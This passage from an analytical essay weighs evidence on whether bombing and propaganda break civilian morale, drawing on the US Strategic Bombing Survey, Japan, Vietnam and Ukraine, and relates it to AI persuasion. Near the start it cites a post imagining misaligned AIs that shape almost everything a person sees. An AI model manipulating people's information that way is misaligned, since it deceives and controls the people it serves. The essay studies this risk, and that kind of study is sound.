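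Mercier interprets Russian propaganda about Ukraine more narrowly. He thinks the state mostly stopped foreign media from changing Russians' minds, and that Russians kept the low opinion of Ukraine they already had. If so, controlling the media preserves support better than it creates it. A government can often control the media at home, but a foreign attacker rarely can, because the target country has its own newspapers and broadcasters.

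AI could change who controls the channels through which people get information. Nyhan, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade*, mostly side with the sceptics and expect AI to reinforce people's existing habits. But they also warn that states with control over AI development may embed their preferred narratives in the technology. A forum post, *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations*, considers an extreme case in which an AI shapes almost all the information a person sees, including what reaches her through allies and social media. Ordinary assistants were far from that in 2024, when a survey cited by Simon and Altay found that 7 percent of people used generative AI for political news. Tadepalli's evidence doesn't bear on AI control of the channels, because he deliberately left out cases in which an AI runs the platform.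 Much of the sceptics' other evidence doesn't either, because it comes from rich democracies with competing media, as Simon, Altay and Mercier acknowledge.

The third condition is that the message helps people act together when they already agree. Lazarsfeld and Merton's other two factors fall under this condition. "Canalization" means steering an established habit in a new direction, as when an advertiser persuades people who already brush their teeth to change brands. "Supplementation" means backing up the mass media with face-to-face contact in local organisations.

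A message of this sort can have a large effect without changing any opinions. Suppose that 100 people in a town detest the government, and each will protest only if at least 50 others do. If each thinks she is almost alone, nobody will protest. A broadcast that reveals how many there are, and names a time and place, could bring out all 100. Surveys before and after the broadcast would find no change in their attitudes to the government. According to Mercier, the Chinese government floods social networks with celebrity gossip when people are angry about something, partly to stop them from organising.

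This predicts that AI will help small groups with few staff more than large parties that already have organisers. Nyhan and colleagues also expect some of the largest effects among "lower-capacity actors", which can use AI to produce content and monitor people more easily. Invented supporters are a poor substitute for real ones, though, because the deception fails as soon as people turn up to a rally and find nobody else there.

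The view that persuasion depends on conditions can fit any outcome, because a historian can always find some condition that a successful campaign met or a failed one missed. Researchers can test the view only if they identify the condition without looking at the outcome, as they can in a natural experiment.

### Where the three views part

The three views give different answers to four questions:

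1. Does pressure lower morale in proportion to its amount? Douhet and Cherwell expected more bombing to do more damage to morale until it collapsed. Sceptics expect diminishing returns, because attention runs out and the people who are easiest to persuade move first. On the conditional view, another million posts will change little unless they help to bring about one of the three conditions.

2. Does low morale become action? Douhet took this for granted. Sceptics expect many people to lose faith in a government without acting on it. Those who hold the conditional view expect action where people can organise and have some chance of success.

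3. Does control of the channel matter more than skill? Schroeder and colleagues expect a great deal from skill, such as testing messages quickly and imitating a person's neighbours. The conditional view gives more weight to control. Mercier thinks that distrust limits both, but he allows that a single official channel is enough for people who pay little attention to the news.

4. Does AI's advantage in conversation survive ordinary use? Hackenburg and colleagues traced the advantage to how much information an AI can produce quickly. After coaching, human experts could match an AI that had to write at human speed and length. An advantage of that kind requires someone willing to read long, dense replies, and sceptics doubt that many people will. The conditional view predicts that it will survive mainly where people already rely on an assistant and seldom check its answers elsewhere.

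## What the US survey of bombed Germany found

The Allied bombing of Germany tested, on a scale no experimenter could match, whether more pressure keeps lowering morale and whether people with low morale act on it. About 22 million Germans, nearly a third of the prewar population, lived in places that Allied aircraft attacked. The United States Strategic Bombing Survey estimated that the raids killed 305,000 civilians, wounded 780,000 and destroyed nearly 1.9 million homes, about a tenth of the country's housing. If each home held three or four people, some 6 or 7 million people lost their homes. Cherwell had expected most of the 22 million people in Germany's larger towns to lose theirs.

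### How the staff measured morale

The 34 towns in the sample ranged from unbombed towns to Cologne, which had taken about 47,000 tons of bombs. All were in the American, British and French zones of occupation, so the sample left out Berlin, Leipzig and Dresden. Most of the interviewers were psychologists or social scientists who knew German well. They asked broad questions and let people answer at length.

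The survey used two questionnaires. Every third person who had lived through bombing got the direct version. Most of its 45 questions were about raids, including what the first big raid was like, whether people got used to them, and whom they blamed. Everyone else got the indirect version, which covered life under the occupation, prices, leaders and the reasons for the defeat before asking about air raids. The indirect version is the better basis for comparing towns because it did not steer people towards the subject of bombing.

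The staff scored the answers for signs of high or low morale, such as trusting the leadership or wanting to give up, and added the scores into an index. Airminded's *How to break morale and how to forget a war* reproduces a diagram from the report that shows how they pictured bombing's effect on morale. Bombs with labels such as "killed" and "homes destroyed" fall on a building called "will to resist", whose layers include belief in victory and confidence in leaders. Propaganda, air-raid protection, relief work and police terror prop up the walls.

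The staff also used evidence that did not depend on what Germans told their occupiers. They analysed 2,200 captured letters that civilians had written during the war, and had more than 2,200 foreign workers fill in questionnaires about the Germans they had known. They also read German officials' secret reports on the public mood, including 33 monthly reports from Main Franconia, a district of Bavaria, that began in February 1942. Each source could be biased, because letter-writers feared the censor, foreign workers wanted Germany to lose, and officials liked to report what their superiors wanted to hear. But like the interviews, these sources indicate that bombing depressed people. The Franconian officials named air raids as a main influence on morale in 20 of their 33 reports, and only the Eastern Front mattered more to them. Among the foreign workers, 84 percent of Russians, 75 percent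 of Italians and 71 percent of French thought bombing had convinced their German acquaintances that they couldn't go on.

### Bombing did not stiffen resistance

The Survey's staff looked for Germans whom bombing had made more determined and found very few, although people often sum up the wartime evidence by saying that bombing only strengthens a population's resolve. Psychologists and social scientists read 500 of the interviews in full and judged each person's morale at the beginning and end of the war. The share with high morale fell from 32 percent to 6 percent, while the share with low morale rose from 17 percent to 78 percent. They found nobody whose morale bombing had permanently raised, and only 2 percent whose morale it had raised temporarily. The staff acknowledged that interviews during the war might have found more of these temporary rises.

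Joseph Goebbels, the Nazi propaganda minister, was among those who claimed that bombing stiffened morale. In December 1943 he wrote that the hammer blows of fate were striking iron and only made it harder. Security service reports from the period suggest that much of the public was sceptical.

The survey also found little sign of a rally effect. About a third of the people interviewed blamed the Allies for the raids, and about half said without qualification that they did not. Many in the second group pointed out that Germany had bombed cities too. On the indirect questionnaire, 36 percent of people in the most heavily bombed cities blamed the Allies, compared with 37 percent in the unbombed towns. Much of the anger was directed at the Nazi leaders, who had started the air war and could not stop the bombers. A young woman who had sheltered in a Duisburg cellar in October 1944 recalled people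 praying, crying, and saying that they had the Führer to thank for this.

Some people did rally to the regime. Convinced Nazis blamed the Allies more as the bombing got heavier. One informant in Hamburg said that the raids had driven the middle classes closer to the regime, because only victory could restore what they had lost, while workers turned further against it. Jun and Lee warn that an average can hide this kind of movement in both directions. In Germany, though, the move away from the regime was clearly larger.

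It is harder to say how much bombing contributed to the fall in morale, because the answer depends on the question asked. When asked what had been hardest for civilians, 91 percent of people named bombing. The experts who read the 500 interviews judged it the main cause of lost morale in 36 percent of cases, and put other military events first in 44 percent. Military defeats did more than bombing to convince people that Germany would lose, and only 15 percent gave air raids as the reason they had come to think so.

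### The first tons and the last

The staff sorted the towns into four groups by the total weight of bombs that had fallen on each during the war. The indirect questionnaire gave these results:

| | Unbombed | About 500 tons | About 6,000 tons | About 30,000 tons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High morale on the index | 56% | 51% | 42% | 44% |
| Willing to accept unconditional surrender | 51% | 54% | 59% | 59% |
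| Believed the leaders wanted what was best for them | 62% | 52% | 44% | 48% |
| Took up listening to Allied radio during the war | 27% | 38% | 35% | 36% |

The cut-off for "high" morale was the staff's own, so the 56 percent doesn't mean that most people in unbombed towns still supported the war. The differences between the towns are more informative. Dividing the change in the index by the extra bombs gives the effect of each additional 1,000 tons on a town:

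- Between no bombs and 500 tons, the share with high morale fell by 5 points, a rate of 10 points per 1,000 tons.
- Between 500 and 6,000 tons, it fell by 9 points, or about 1.6 points per 1,000 tons.
- Between 6,000 and 30,000 tons, it rose by 2 points, or less than 0.1 of a point per 1,000 tons.

The Survey's summary describes the drop between unbombed and lightly bombed towns as the biggest. That is true per ton, but the next drop on the index was larger in absolute terms. The estimate for the first 500 tons is also the least certain of the three. It rests on 278 people in the lightly bombed towns, and the list of tonnages has only four towns in that range (Lübeck, Wetzlar, Kempten and Speyer). With samples of this size, the margin of error on a 5-point gap is about 7 points either way, so chance alone could have produced it. The scanned text of the report also has some garbled digits,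 and a second table gives high morale in undamaged towns as 59 percent instead of 56. If 59 is right, the first drop was 16 points per 1,000 tons.

The evidence that the effect levelled off is much stronger. The most heavily bombed cities received about five times the tonnage of the middle group, yet people there were no more willing to surrender, slightly more trusting of their leaders, and about as likely to listen to Allied radio. When interviewers asked whether news of raids on other cities had weakened people's will to see the war through, 79 percent said yes in both the lightly bombed and the middle group, compared with 72 percent in the most heavily bombed cities and 71 percent in unbombed towns.

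Tonnage is a crude measure of what residents experienced, because big cities received more bombs but also had more people. Bremen received about 55 times as many tons as Lübeck, but only about 20 times as many per inhabitant. The staff therefore sorted the towns again by the proportion of buildings destroyed. Morale was lower in slightly damaged towns than in undamaged ones, and on most measures it was lower still in towns that had lost between 20 and 39 percent of their buildings. Above that level of destruction, it differed little and in no consistent direction. The summary adds that morale was no worse in the most heavily bombed towns than in towns of the same size that had been hit far less heavily.

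The German figures contradict Cherwell's extrapolation from Hull, because each ton of bombs did less damage to morale as the total tonnage rose.

### Why more bombs stopped working

The staff's simplest explanation was that the most demoralised people had left. Raids drove nearly 5 million Germans to other areas, most of them after June 1943, and those who had suffered worst were probably the most likely to leave. Anyone who had not returned by the summer of 1945 was missing from the interviews in their home city. If the most demoralised people were among them, their absence explains some of the levelling off.

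Personal loss fits this explanation. When the staff ignored tonnage and grouped people by what had happened to them, they found no levelling off:

- Among those whom bombing had not directly harmed, 59 percent had high morale.
- Among those with damaged property only, 53 percent did.
- Among those who had also lost sleep or health, 43 percent did.
- Among those with an injury or death in the immediate family, 35 percent did.

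Extra bombs moved few people further down this list. The share of interviewees with serious losses, meaning the last two groups, was 53 percent in the lightly bombed towns, 67 percent in the middle group of towns and 72 percent in the most heavily bombed cities. The last increase, of only 5 points, took another 24,000 tons of bombs per city. The staff attributed this to the missing evacuees, but later raids must also have hit many districts already in ruins and people who had already lost their homes. Either way, the bombers were running out of new people to affect, as an advertiser does when a repeated advertisement reaches the same viewers.

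The staff then compared people with similar losses across the four groups of towns. Morale still fell fastest with the first bombs on 85 percent of the measures among people who had lost little, and on 60 percent among the worst-hit. So neither evacuation nor the number of victims could explain all of the levelling off.

Their other explanation was apathy. In the most heavily bombed cities, 12 percent of people answering the direct questionnaire mentioned apathy or fatigue, a larger share than in the other bombed towns. Someone who spends all day finding water and shelter may stop thinking about whether the leaders are any good. An official near Lüneburg wrote in August 1944 that many people had become fatalists, left everything to the leadership, and could not imagine that it would abuse their trust. On the Survey's index, such a person might score higher for morale than an angry neighbour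 who listened to the BBC. Heavy bombing could therefore improve the score without making anyone keener on the war. The staff admitted that they had too few measures of apathy to prove this.

Terror seems to have had surprisingly little effect on morale. The survey staff compared how frightened people had been in raids with other measures of morale, and found a relationship in only 3 of 36 comparisons. Frightened people were no more willing to surrender than calm ones, although Douhet had assumed that terrified civilians would demand peace.

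### Why low morale did not become revolt

German officials used two words for morale, *Stimmung* for how people felt and *Haltung* for how they behaved. In their reports, they often admitted that *Stimmung* was terrible but insisted that *Haltung* was good, and one official wrote that *Haltung* was what really mattered. A security service report of March 1944 attributed the population's good conduct mainly to official pressure and the fear of punishment.

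The fear was well founded. In 1944 the Gestapo arrested roughly one in every 1,200 German adults for a political or religious offence. Courts passed 926 death sentences in 1940 and 5,336 in 1943, counting Germans and foreign workers. The police also had a large network of unpaid informers, so people who wanted to resist could not easily tell whom to trust.

People also kept working for reasons that had nothing to do with the police. The woman from the Duisburg cellar had worked in a steelworks kitchen until May 1944. When the interviewer asked why she hadn't taken more time off, she said that she thought it was her duty to work, that staying away was forbidden, and that she needed the money.

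Bombing also hindered the people who were trying to organise opposition. Opposition groups existed in most German cities, but raids cut their communications and wore out their members. People in Hanover told the staff that families were too busy surviving to prepare for a revolution. Yet group members said that raids also made the public readier to listen to them. Deserters could hide in the ruins, and a raid gave saboteurs a chance to tamper with Gestapo files. Of 58 industrial managers and workers' representatives the staff questioned in five heavily bombed cities, 13 mentioned active opposition groups and only 4 knew of a specific act of sabotage.

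Low morale showed mainly in absence and slow work. The survey's staff estimated that absenteeism in the last six to eight months of the war took an extra 15 percent of scheduled hours, and that those who did turn up produced at least 10 percent less per hour. They thought low morale caused a substantial part of this loss, but could not separate its effect from those of wrecked transport and exhaustion. German arms output was still 25 percent higher in 1944 than in 1943, and began to fall only in August 1944, long after most Germans had stopped believing in victory.

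The economist John Kenneth Galbraith, one of the Survey's directors, suggested in *The Affluent Society* (1958) that city bombing might even have helped German arms production, because the raids on Hamburg had pushed people out of inessential jobs and into war work. The strategist Bernard Brodie, in *Strategy in the Missile Age* (1959), accepted that bombing had badly depressed German civilians, but argued that their mood mattered little while they still had to earn a living and obey the state. The morale division's evidence for the period up to the autumn of 1944 fits Brodie's reading well. The division's staff believed that despair began to reduce output after that, but by then Germany was also losing territory, fuel and railways.

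### Problems with the evidence

The dates when people said they had first believed Germany would lose are the figures in the report that are hardest to explain by bombing. Half of those who answered had come to this view by 15 October 1942 in the unbombed towns, by 1 August 1942 in both the lightly and the most heavily bombed groups, and by 1 April 1942 in the group between them. Most of the bombs had yet to fall. Hamburg took about 1,000 tons in 1942, out of more than 41,000 in the whole war. Raids in 1943 and 1944 therefore cannot explain why these people expected defeat.

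Germans may not have lost confidence in victory as early as they later said. The Franconian reports described morale as good in February 1942, and in May they recorded hopes of finishing the war in Russia that year. Yet 38 percent of Germans told the Americans that they had thought the war lost before January 1942, when German armies held most of Europe. Officials had reason to exaggerate confidence, but it seems likely that many Germans, after the defeat, remembered expecting it earlier than they had.

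Comparisons between towns would still hold if people everywhere misremembered to the same degree. But according to these answers, a six-month gap between the unbombed towns and the middle group had opened before the heavy raids, which suggests the towns already differed in their politics.

The staff's tables allow a partial check on this. Belief in the Nazi cause affected morale far more than bombing did. In the most heavily bombed cities, 20 percent of people the interviewers rated as ideological Nazis had been willing to surrender, compared with 65 percent of non-Nazis. In the unbombed towns, the figures were 14 percent and 65 percent. Taken at face value, these figures imply that heavy bombing made no difference to non-Nazis. But the interviewers based their ratings on the same conversations, and may have classed a Nazi who had lost faith under the bombs as a non-Nazi. Party membership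 is a somewhat better guide, although some people surely concealed it. Willingness to surrender was 6 points higher in heavily bombed cities than in unbombed towns among members, and 7 points higher among non-members. The gap in the whole sample was 8 points, so membership accounts for little of it.

The opposite bias, from the raids' effect on people who escaped them, may have been large. In unbombed towns, 88 percent of people named bombing as the hardest thing civilians had to bear, and 71 percent said that news from other cities had weakened their will. Evacuees carried much of this news and exaggerated it. In August 1943, people from Hamburg were telling their hosts around Würzburg of half a million dead, more than the survey staff's estimate of bombing deaths in all of Germany for the whole war. Bombing may therefore have lowered German morale by far more than the 12 points that separate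 unbombed towns from the most heavily bombed cities, and some of the levelling off may have occurred only because the news had already reached everyone.

Despite these problems, the direction of the effect is fairly certain, because evidence from the letters, the foreign workers and the secret reports supports it, but its size remains uncertain. Economists have since turned to the records of treason trials, which at least do not depend on what people chose to remember in 1945.

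### What wartime measurement might have changed

Neither side had measured morale properly during the war. German officials collected gossip and impressions without sampling, and the Allied command did not use even the preliminary information it had. The Survey's staff thought this a serious mistake. They concluded from their pilot studies of prisoners, captured letters and foreign workers that the Allies could have learned during the war which kinds of bombing lowered morale most, then spread lighter raids over as many towns as possible and timed their propaganda to match. The staff wrote that the effect on morale could then have been much greater, "perhaps even crucial".

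Going by the survey's percentages, spreading the bombs might have demoralised more people. If an air force drops 30,000 tons on one city of 600,000 people, the share with high morale falls by 12 points, or 72,000 people. If it instead drops 500 tons on each of 60 towns of 60,000 people, the share falls by 5 points among 3.6 million, or 180,000 people, which is two and a half times as many. This assumes that the shaky 5-point figure is right and that people in the 60 towns had not already lost heart from hearing about raids elsewhere.

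"Crucial" is a much larger claim, and the staff gave little support for it. In the 60 towns, 51 percent of people would still have had high morale, and the rest would still have faced the same police and needed wages. The staff were also social scientists making a case for their own methods. Their more modest point, that an attacker who measures results can stop wasting effort, is convincing. The Allies went on bombing Cologne for almost three years after the first great raid of May 1942 without finding out what the later bombs did to morale. The point also applies to the rapid message tests that Schroeder and colleagues expect AI swarms to run.

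## Whether other bombing campaigns broke civilian will

Germany could be a special case, because its people lived under a police state that executed defeatists. Air forces have also bombed democracies, such as Britain and Ukraine, and villages in South Vietnam where two sides were still competing for people's loyalty. We can use these cases to check whether bombing breaks civilian will when there is no Gestapo to suppress defeatism.

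### Britain under the Blitz

German bombers killed more than 40,000 British civilians between September 1940 and May 1941. Zuckerman's team questioned people in Hull months after the worst raids, but Mass-Observation, a research organisation that sent people to watch and listen in the streets, reached bombed towns sooner. In Coventry, just after the raid of 14 November 1940, its observers reported more open hysteria and terror in one evening than they had seen elsewhere in the previous two months. Even so, most of the city's workers were back in the factories within weeks.

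In *Civilian Morale during the Second World War* (2004), Jones, Woolven and colleagues re-examined psychiatric assessments and London hospital records. They concluded that many people had suffered distress, but civilians coped much better than planners had predicted, partly because many had a job to do.

The psychiatrist J. T. MacCurdy suggested an explanation in 1943 for why people coped, and the American psychologist Irving Janis developed it in *Air War and Emotional Stress* (1951). People who feel the blast or see someone die (a near miss) often stay badly frightened. People who hear the sirens and explosions but are unhurt (a remote miss) tend to grow calmer with each raid. A raid on a large city produces far more remote misses than near ones, so most inhabitants adapt.

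The German interviews only partly fit this theory. Bereaved and injured families had the lowest morale, but light bombing doesn't seem to have emboldened anyone, and fear had little to do with willingness to surrender.

The Blitz is also the source of the popular belief that bombing raises morale. The U.S. Strategic Bombing Survey's *The Effects of Strategic Bombing on Japanese Morale* (1947) reports that the survey's morale staff examined the British evidence and concluded that the supposed rise was more propaganda than fact. The weaker claim, that British morale held, is true. But the main raids stopped after eight months, when Germany turned its forces against Russia, so nobody knows what another two years of bombing would have done.

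### Japan

American aircraft dropped 160,800 tons of bombs on Japan's home islands, less than an eighth of the tonnage dropped inside Germany. According to the U.S. Strategic Bombing Survey's summary report on the Pacific war, the raids on Japan did about as much physical damage because they came closer together and the targets were smaller and more vulnerable. The raids destroyed some 40 percent of the built-up area of 66 cities, and about 8.5 million people left for safer places.

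Between 10 November and 29 December 1945, interviewers of Japanese ancestry questioned about 3,150 civilians for the Survey. They left specific questions about bombing until late in the conversation. The sample excluded a few outlying regions and anyone who had served in the armed forces. Its casualty figures imply 900,000 deaths from bombing, while Japanese official records suggest about 330,000, which is a reason for caution about its accuracy.

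The interviewers asked when people had first felt certain that Japan could not win. The share who had reached that point rose as follows:

- June 1944: 2 percent
- December 1944: 10 percent
- March 1945: 19 percent
- June 1945: 46 percent
- Just before the surrender: 68 percent

By the end, 64 percent had also come to feel personally unable to go on with the war. People named air attack more often than anything else as the reason they began to doubt victory (34 percent, compared with 28 percent for military defeats). Shortages of food and other goods did more to make people feel they could not carry on than to make them expect defeat.

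Confidence dropped most steeply after the fire raids began in March 1945, but the government cut the food ration at about the same time, and Okinawa fell in June. Comparing bombed with unbombed people should help separate these causes, and the differences between them were small. Among people bombed more than once, 8 percent said they had never doubted victory, compared with 12 percent of those never bombed.

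The Survey's staff thought the gap was small because the effect of bombing had spread everywhere. American planes crossed the whole country unopposed, 57 percent of rural people had been through a raid or an alert, and evacuees carried their stories into the villages. This is plausible, and something similar happened in Germany. But the gap would also be small if hunger and defeat had caused most of the decline in morale, and the interviews can't rule that out.

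The U.S. Strategic Bombing Survey found no case in which sustained bombing had raised Japanese morale. The one possible exception was the Doolittle raid of April 1942, when a few American bombers did little damage and Japan could still hit back. Most Japanese, like most Germans, blamed their own leaders for the raids. Only about a tenth blamed the United States, though the Americans asking them had just occupied their country.

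Fear of defeat did more than anything else to keep Japanese civilians going. Of those asked what they had expected if Japan lost, 68 percent said brutality, starvation, enslavement or annihilation. A munitions worker in Hagi had learned at school that Americans would torture her, and thought it would be better to die with her family.

Low morale had little visible effect on what people did. About three in five workers admitted missing at least a day of work in 1945, mostly because they were ill, had to provide for their families, or had no usable factory or transport. Workers with the highest morale missed the least, but among everyone else absence had no clear relation to morale. The Survey's staff judged that most Japanese would probably have faced death passively if the Emperor had ordered them to fight on. Two-thirds of the country had come to believe Japan was losing, which would be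 a major success for a propagandist, but that belief didn't lead to a revolt.

### Why Japan surrendered

A small group of courtiers, admirals and former prime ministers brought about Japan's surrender, and the Survey's staff found nothing democratic in the process. Public morale affected the group indirectly. Prince Konoye, one of its members, said they feared that a longer war would lead to communism and the downfall of the upper classes. They also counted on a weary public not to support a coup by army officers who wanted to fight on.

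Japan's leaders knew little about what the public thought. Police reports on the popular mood hardly circulated within the government until the last months of the war, because officials feared how the zealots would react. A cabinet survey of June 1945 reported that morale was high but that people were losing confidence in their leaders. Its compiler later told the Americans that he had thought morale was poor.

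Historians still disagree about what finally led Japan to surrender. The Survey's staff thought Japan would probably have surrendered before November 1945, and certainly by the end of the year, even without the atomic bombs or the Soviet declaration of war. Sadao Asada and Richard Frank argue that the bombing of Hiroshima on 6 August was decisive. *The Atomic Bombs and the Soviet Invasion* (Hasegawa, 2007) gives more weight to the Soviet attack on Japanese-held Manchuria three days later.

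He argues largely from dates. On 7 August the cabinet only sent investigators to Hiroshima and agreed to lodge a protest, and the foreign minister cabled Moscow again, hoping the Soviet Union would mediate. The Supreme War Council did not meet until 9 August, after the Soviet attack had ended that hope. The Emperor's own explanations don't settle the argument. The Nuclear Museum points out that he cited the atomic bomb in his broadcast to the public but the Soviet invasion in a later message to the troops.

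Hasegawa also thinks Japan's leaders would have sacrificed millions more people to preserve the imperial system. In his view, the destruction worried those closest to the Emperor mainly because it might provoke a revolt that would end that system. If he and the Survey's staff are right, civilian despair mattered because a few men feared a revolt that was less likely than they thought.

### Comparing many campaigns

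The political scientist Robert Pape examined 40 strategic air campaigns, from the First World War to the Gulf War of 1991, for his book *Bombing to Win* (1996). For each campaign, he asked whether the target gave in to the attacker's demands and how much air power contributed. He distinguished punishment, which hurts civilians until their government gives in, from denial, which makes the government's military plan fail. Pape later wrote in *Hammer and Anvil* that denial had worked most often and punishment rarely, if ever.

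American bombing of North Vietnam between 1965 and 1968 failed to stop its support for the insurgency in the South. The bombing of 1972 killed fewer civilians and did less economic damage, but it helped persuade the North to negotiate. Pape attributes the difference to the North's switch by then from guerrilla warfare to a conventional invasion, which needed massed troops and supplies that aircraft could destroy. He accepts that the bombing of Serbia in 1999 may be an exception to his rule about punishment, but thinks the threat of a ground invasion better explains Serbia's retreat from Kosovo.

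Horowitz and Reiter (2001), in *When Does Aerial Bombing Work?*, collected every attempt to coerce a country with air power between 1917 and 1999. They used probit analysis, which estimates how each factor changes the probability of success when the others stay the same. Of the 53 attempts, 19 (36 percent) succeeded, according to a passage quoted in The Dish's *How Effective Is Air Power?* (2013). Attempts were more likely to succeed when the target's armed forces were vulnerable, but the vulnerability of its civilians made no detectable difference.

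These studies are about whether governments gave in, so they can't tell us whether civilians despaired. They also depend on the researcher's judgement when several pressures coincide, as they did in Japan. In a study for the research organisation RAND, Hosmer (1996), in *Psychological Effects of U.S. Air Operations in Four Wars*, gave bombing somewhat more credit. He thought its psychological effects had hastened Japan's surrender and influenced Italy's decision to seek peace in 1943. But both countries' armed forces had already suffered repeated defeats. He found that strategic bombing had helped to win concessions only when enemy leaders:

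- faced defeat or stalemate on the battlefield
- expected no better terms if they waited
- thought further damage would cost them more than the concession
- could neither stop the attacks nor retaliate effectively

Civilian morale isn't on the list.

Bombing has broken the will of soldiers more visibly than that of civilians, partly because soldiers can desert or surrender, while civilians are already at home. Pape writes that in six weeks of 1991, bombing killed over 30,000 Iraqi troops and led another 100,000 to desert. Hosmer found that mass surrender and desertion came when troops faced sustained attack, ran short of food, and then met a ground offensive.

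### A rounding rule in Vietnam

It is hard to tell how bombing affects people's loyalties by comparing bombed places with others, because air forces tend to bomb villages that already support the enemy. Those villages would look hostile afterwards even if the bombs had changed nobody's mind. The economists Dell and Querubin, in *Nation building through foreign intervention*, found an accident that let them avoid this problem.

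During the Vietnam War, American officials rated the security of hamlets in South Vietnam to help decide which ones to bomb. A computer combined the answers to 169 questions about security, politics and the local economy into a score from 1 (very insecure) to 5 (very secure), then rounded it to the nearest whole number. The computer could not save or print the exact scores, so air force planners saw only the rounded ones.

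A hamlet that scored 2.49 was nearly identical to one that scored 2.51, but the planners saw only the rounded scores, 2 and 3, and were more likely to bomb the hamlet with the 2. Dell and Querubin reconstructed the exact scores and compared hamlets just below each cut-off with those just above it. Nobody had chosen which side of the cut-off these hamlets fell on, so later differences between them can reasonably be attributed to the bombing.

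Dell and Querubin found that bombing increased the communist insurgents' military and political activity, weakened local government, and reduced participation in non-communist civic life. They also compared neighbouring military regions, one of which relied on overwhelming firepower. The firepower plausibly led to more insurgent attacks and worse attitudes towards the Americans and the South Vietnamese government. This finding is less certain, because regions under different commands could differ in other ways.

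The rounding rule provides the best evidence that bombing can change how civilians behave as well as how they feel, and in this case the change hurt the attacker. This evidence covers only hamlets near a cut-off, and the Americans were bombing territory their ally was trying to govern. Angry villagers could also join insurgents who were nearby and already organised, while disillusioned Germans had no comparable group to join.

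### Ukraine

Researchers have surveyed Ukrainians during the bombing, so they haven't had to rely on memories collected after a defeat. Bartusevičius, van Leeuwen and colleagues (2023), in *Russia's attacks on civilians strengthen Ukrainian resistance*, surveyed 1,081 people in March 2022, within weeks of the full-scale invasion, and 811 in April. Getmanski, Grushetsky and colleagues (2025), in *Red lines versus negotiables*, asked about peace talks later in the war.

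*Do Ukrainians still prefer self-defense against Russia at any cost?* (Dill, Howlett and Muller Crepon, 2026) repeated a conjoint experiment from July 2022 with 2,580 people. In a conjoint experiment, people choose between hypothetical outcomes whose features vary at random, such as how many people die and how much land Ukraine gives up, and their choices show how much each feature matters to them. Kyzym's 2026 conference paper *Bombing to Lose* combined fourteen rounds of national surveys with the locations of Russian airstrikes.

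| Study | Date of surveys | Measure of exposure | Outcome | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bartusevičius and colleagues | March and April 2022 | People's own experience and perception of attacks | Motivation to resist | No fall, and victims were more willing to join the fighting |
| Getmanski and colleagues | July 2022 and May 2023 | Exposure to violence | Support for negotiations | Exposure did not harden attitudes at first, but support for a settlement later fell |
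| Dill and colleagues | December 2024 to January 2025 | Violence in the person's area | Willingness to accept concessions | More acceptance of neutrality or lost territory than in 2022, unrelated to local violence |
| Kyzym | Fourteen rounds | A strike shortly before the interview instead of after it | Support for giving up territory | A tentative fall |

These results conflict less than they appear to, partly because the researchers asked about different things. Someone can be eager to fight and still want talks to begin. Getmanski and colleagues found that Ukrainians were flexible on some issues but refused to compromise on others. War-weariness made Ukrainians more willing to make concessions for peace. Dill and colleagues found that they grew more open to neutrality or to losing territory but still categorically rejected Russian control.

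Timing matters too. In April 2022 Russian troops had just retreated from around Kyiv, and resistance was visibly working. By the winter of 2024 the war was almost three years old, its costs had mounted, and it had become uncertain whether Ukraine could recover the territory it had lost.

The measures of exposure also capture different effects. Bartusevičius and colleagues relied on people's own reports of their exposure, and those who stayed in dangerous places may have been more determined to begin with. Dill and colleagues compared areas, so they would miss any effect bombing had on the whole country at once, such as American bombing may have had in Japan.

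Kyzym's design gives the fairest comparison, because whether a missile lands just before or just after an interview is largely chance. But it measures only the immediate reaction to one more strike among people who have already lived through many. He notes that Ukrainians have recently become somewhat more willing to give up land as Russia stepped up its attacks. His natural experiment tentatively suggests that strikes make people less willing to do so, although the trend alone could make the bombing appear to be working. Each strike may make people angrier for a while, even as the length of the war slowly wears them down.

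### Iran

The American air campaign against Iran in 2026 killed Supreme Leader Ali Khamenei on the first night and hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. The two governments signed a memorandum to end the war on 17 June but were exchanging strikes again by early July, according to Small Wars Journal's *Destruction is Not Strategy* (2026).

*Strategic Attack on Iran* (Schmitt, 2026) describes how, by August, five months of American control of the air had caused extensive destruction without making Iran comply. Khamenei's son had succeeded him, the Revolutionary Guard may have grown stronger, and Iran was still blocking most shipping through the Strait of Hormuz. Schmitt suggests that killing Khamenei at the outset led the regime to believe its survival was at stake, and so gave it a reason to endure almost anything.

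None of this shows how ordinary Iranians felt. The government's survival could mean that people had rallied to it, or that they hated it but were afraid to act. Polls taken in wartime Iran would need careful interpretation, since people may suspect that a telephone pollster works for the state, and online polls tend to reach those willing to get round censorship. The campaign is also a poor test of Douhet's theory, because it mainly targeted leaders, air defences, missiles and ships.

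Escalation Trap's *The Air Power Illusion* argues that bombing generally strengthens loyalty and reduces defections, because it arouses nationalist fear and lets a regime tighten control. It cites Germany in 1943 as a clear example. But Germans were losing faith in their leaders even as repression kept them obedient, so the absence of defections is weak evidence that bombing rallies people behind their government, in Iran or elsewhere.

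### When people rally, when they tire, and when it matters

In the Hoover Institution's *Does Attacking Civilian Infrastructure Weaken Or Strengthen A Hostile Regime And Population?* (2026), the military writer Ralph Peters warns that generalisations on this subject are at least as likely to mislead as to enlighten. Any rule has to be tentative because so few cases have been measured well.

People seem most likely to rally when the attack is new, they still expect to win or at least hit back, and they blame the attacker. This was true of Ukraine in early 2022 and, on a tiny scale, of Japan after the Doolittle raid. Later in World War II, Germans and Japanese mostly blamed their own leaders, who could not protect them.

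Weariness builds up over months or years, as defeats and shortages add to the strain of bombing, but it affects some attitudes more than others. Many Japanese gave up on victory while still dreading what defeat would bring, and Ukrainians became more willing to lose land but not to live under Russian control. Even exhausted people have a reason to hold out when an attacker threatens to subjugate them.

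Neither mood is likely to change policy where rulers can ignore the public and think their forces can still achieve something. Nazi Germany fought on with a demoralised population until Allied armies overran it. Elected leaders find it harder to ignore the public, so the modest softening among Ukrainians could affect their government's policy more than a much deeper collapse of morale affected Hitler's.

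## What propaganda aimed at an enemy achieved

Allied aircraft dropped leaflets as well as bombs on German soldiers and civilians, and the BBC broadcast to Germany in German throughout the war. Leaflets, unlike bombs, can work only by informing or persuading, so their results are better evidence of what words can do. The effect of the words is hard to isolate, though, because they usually came with an advancing army or a fleet of bombers.

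### Why German soldiers fought on

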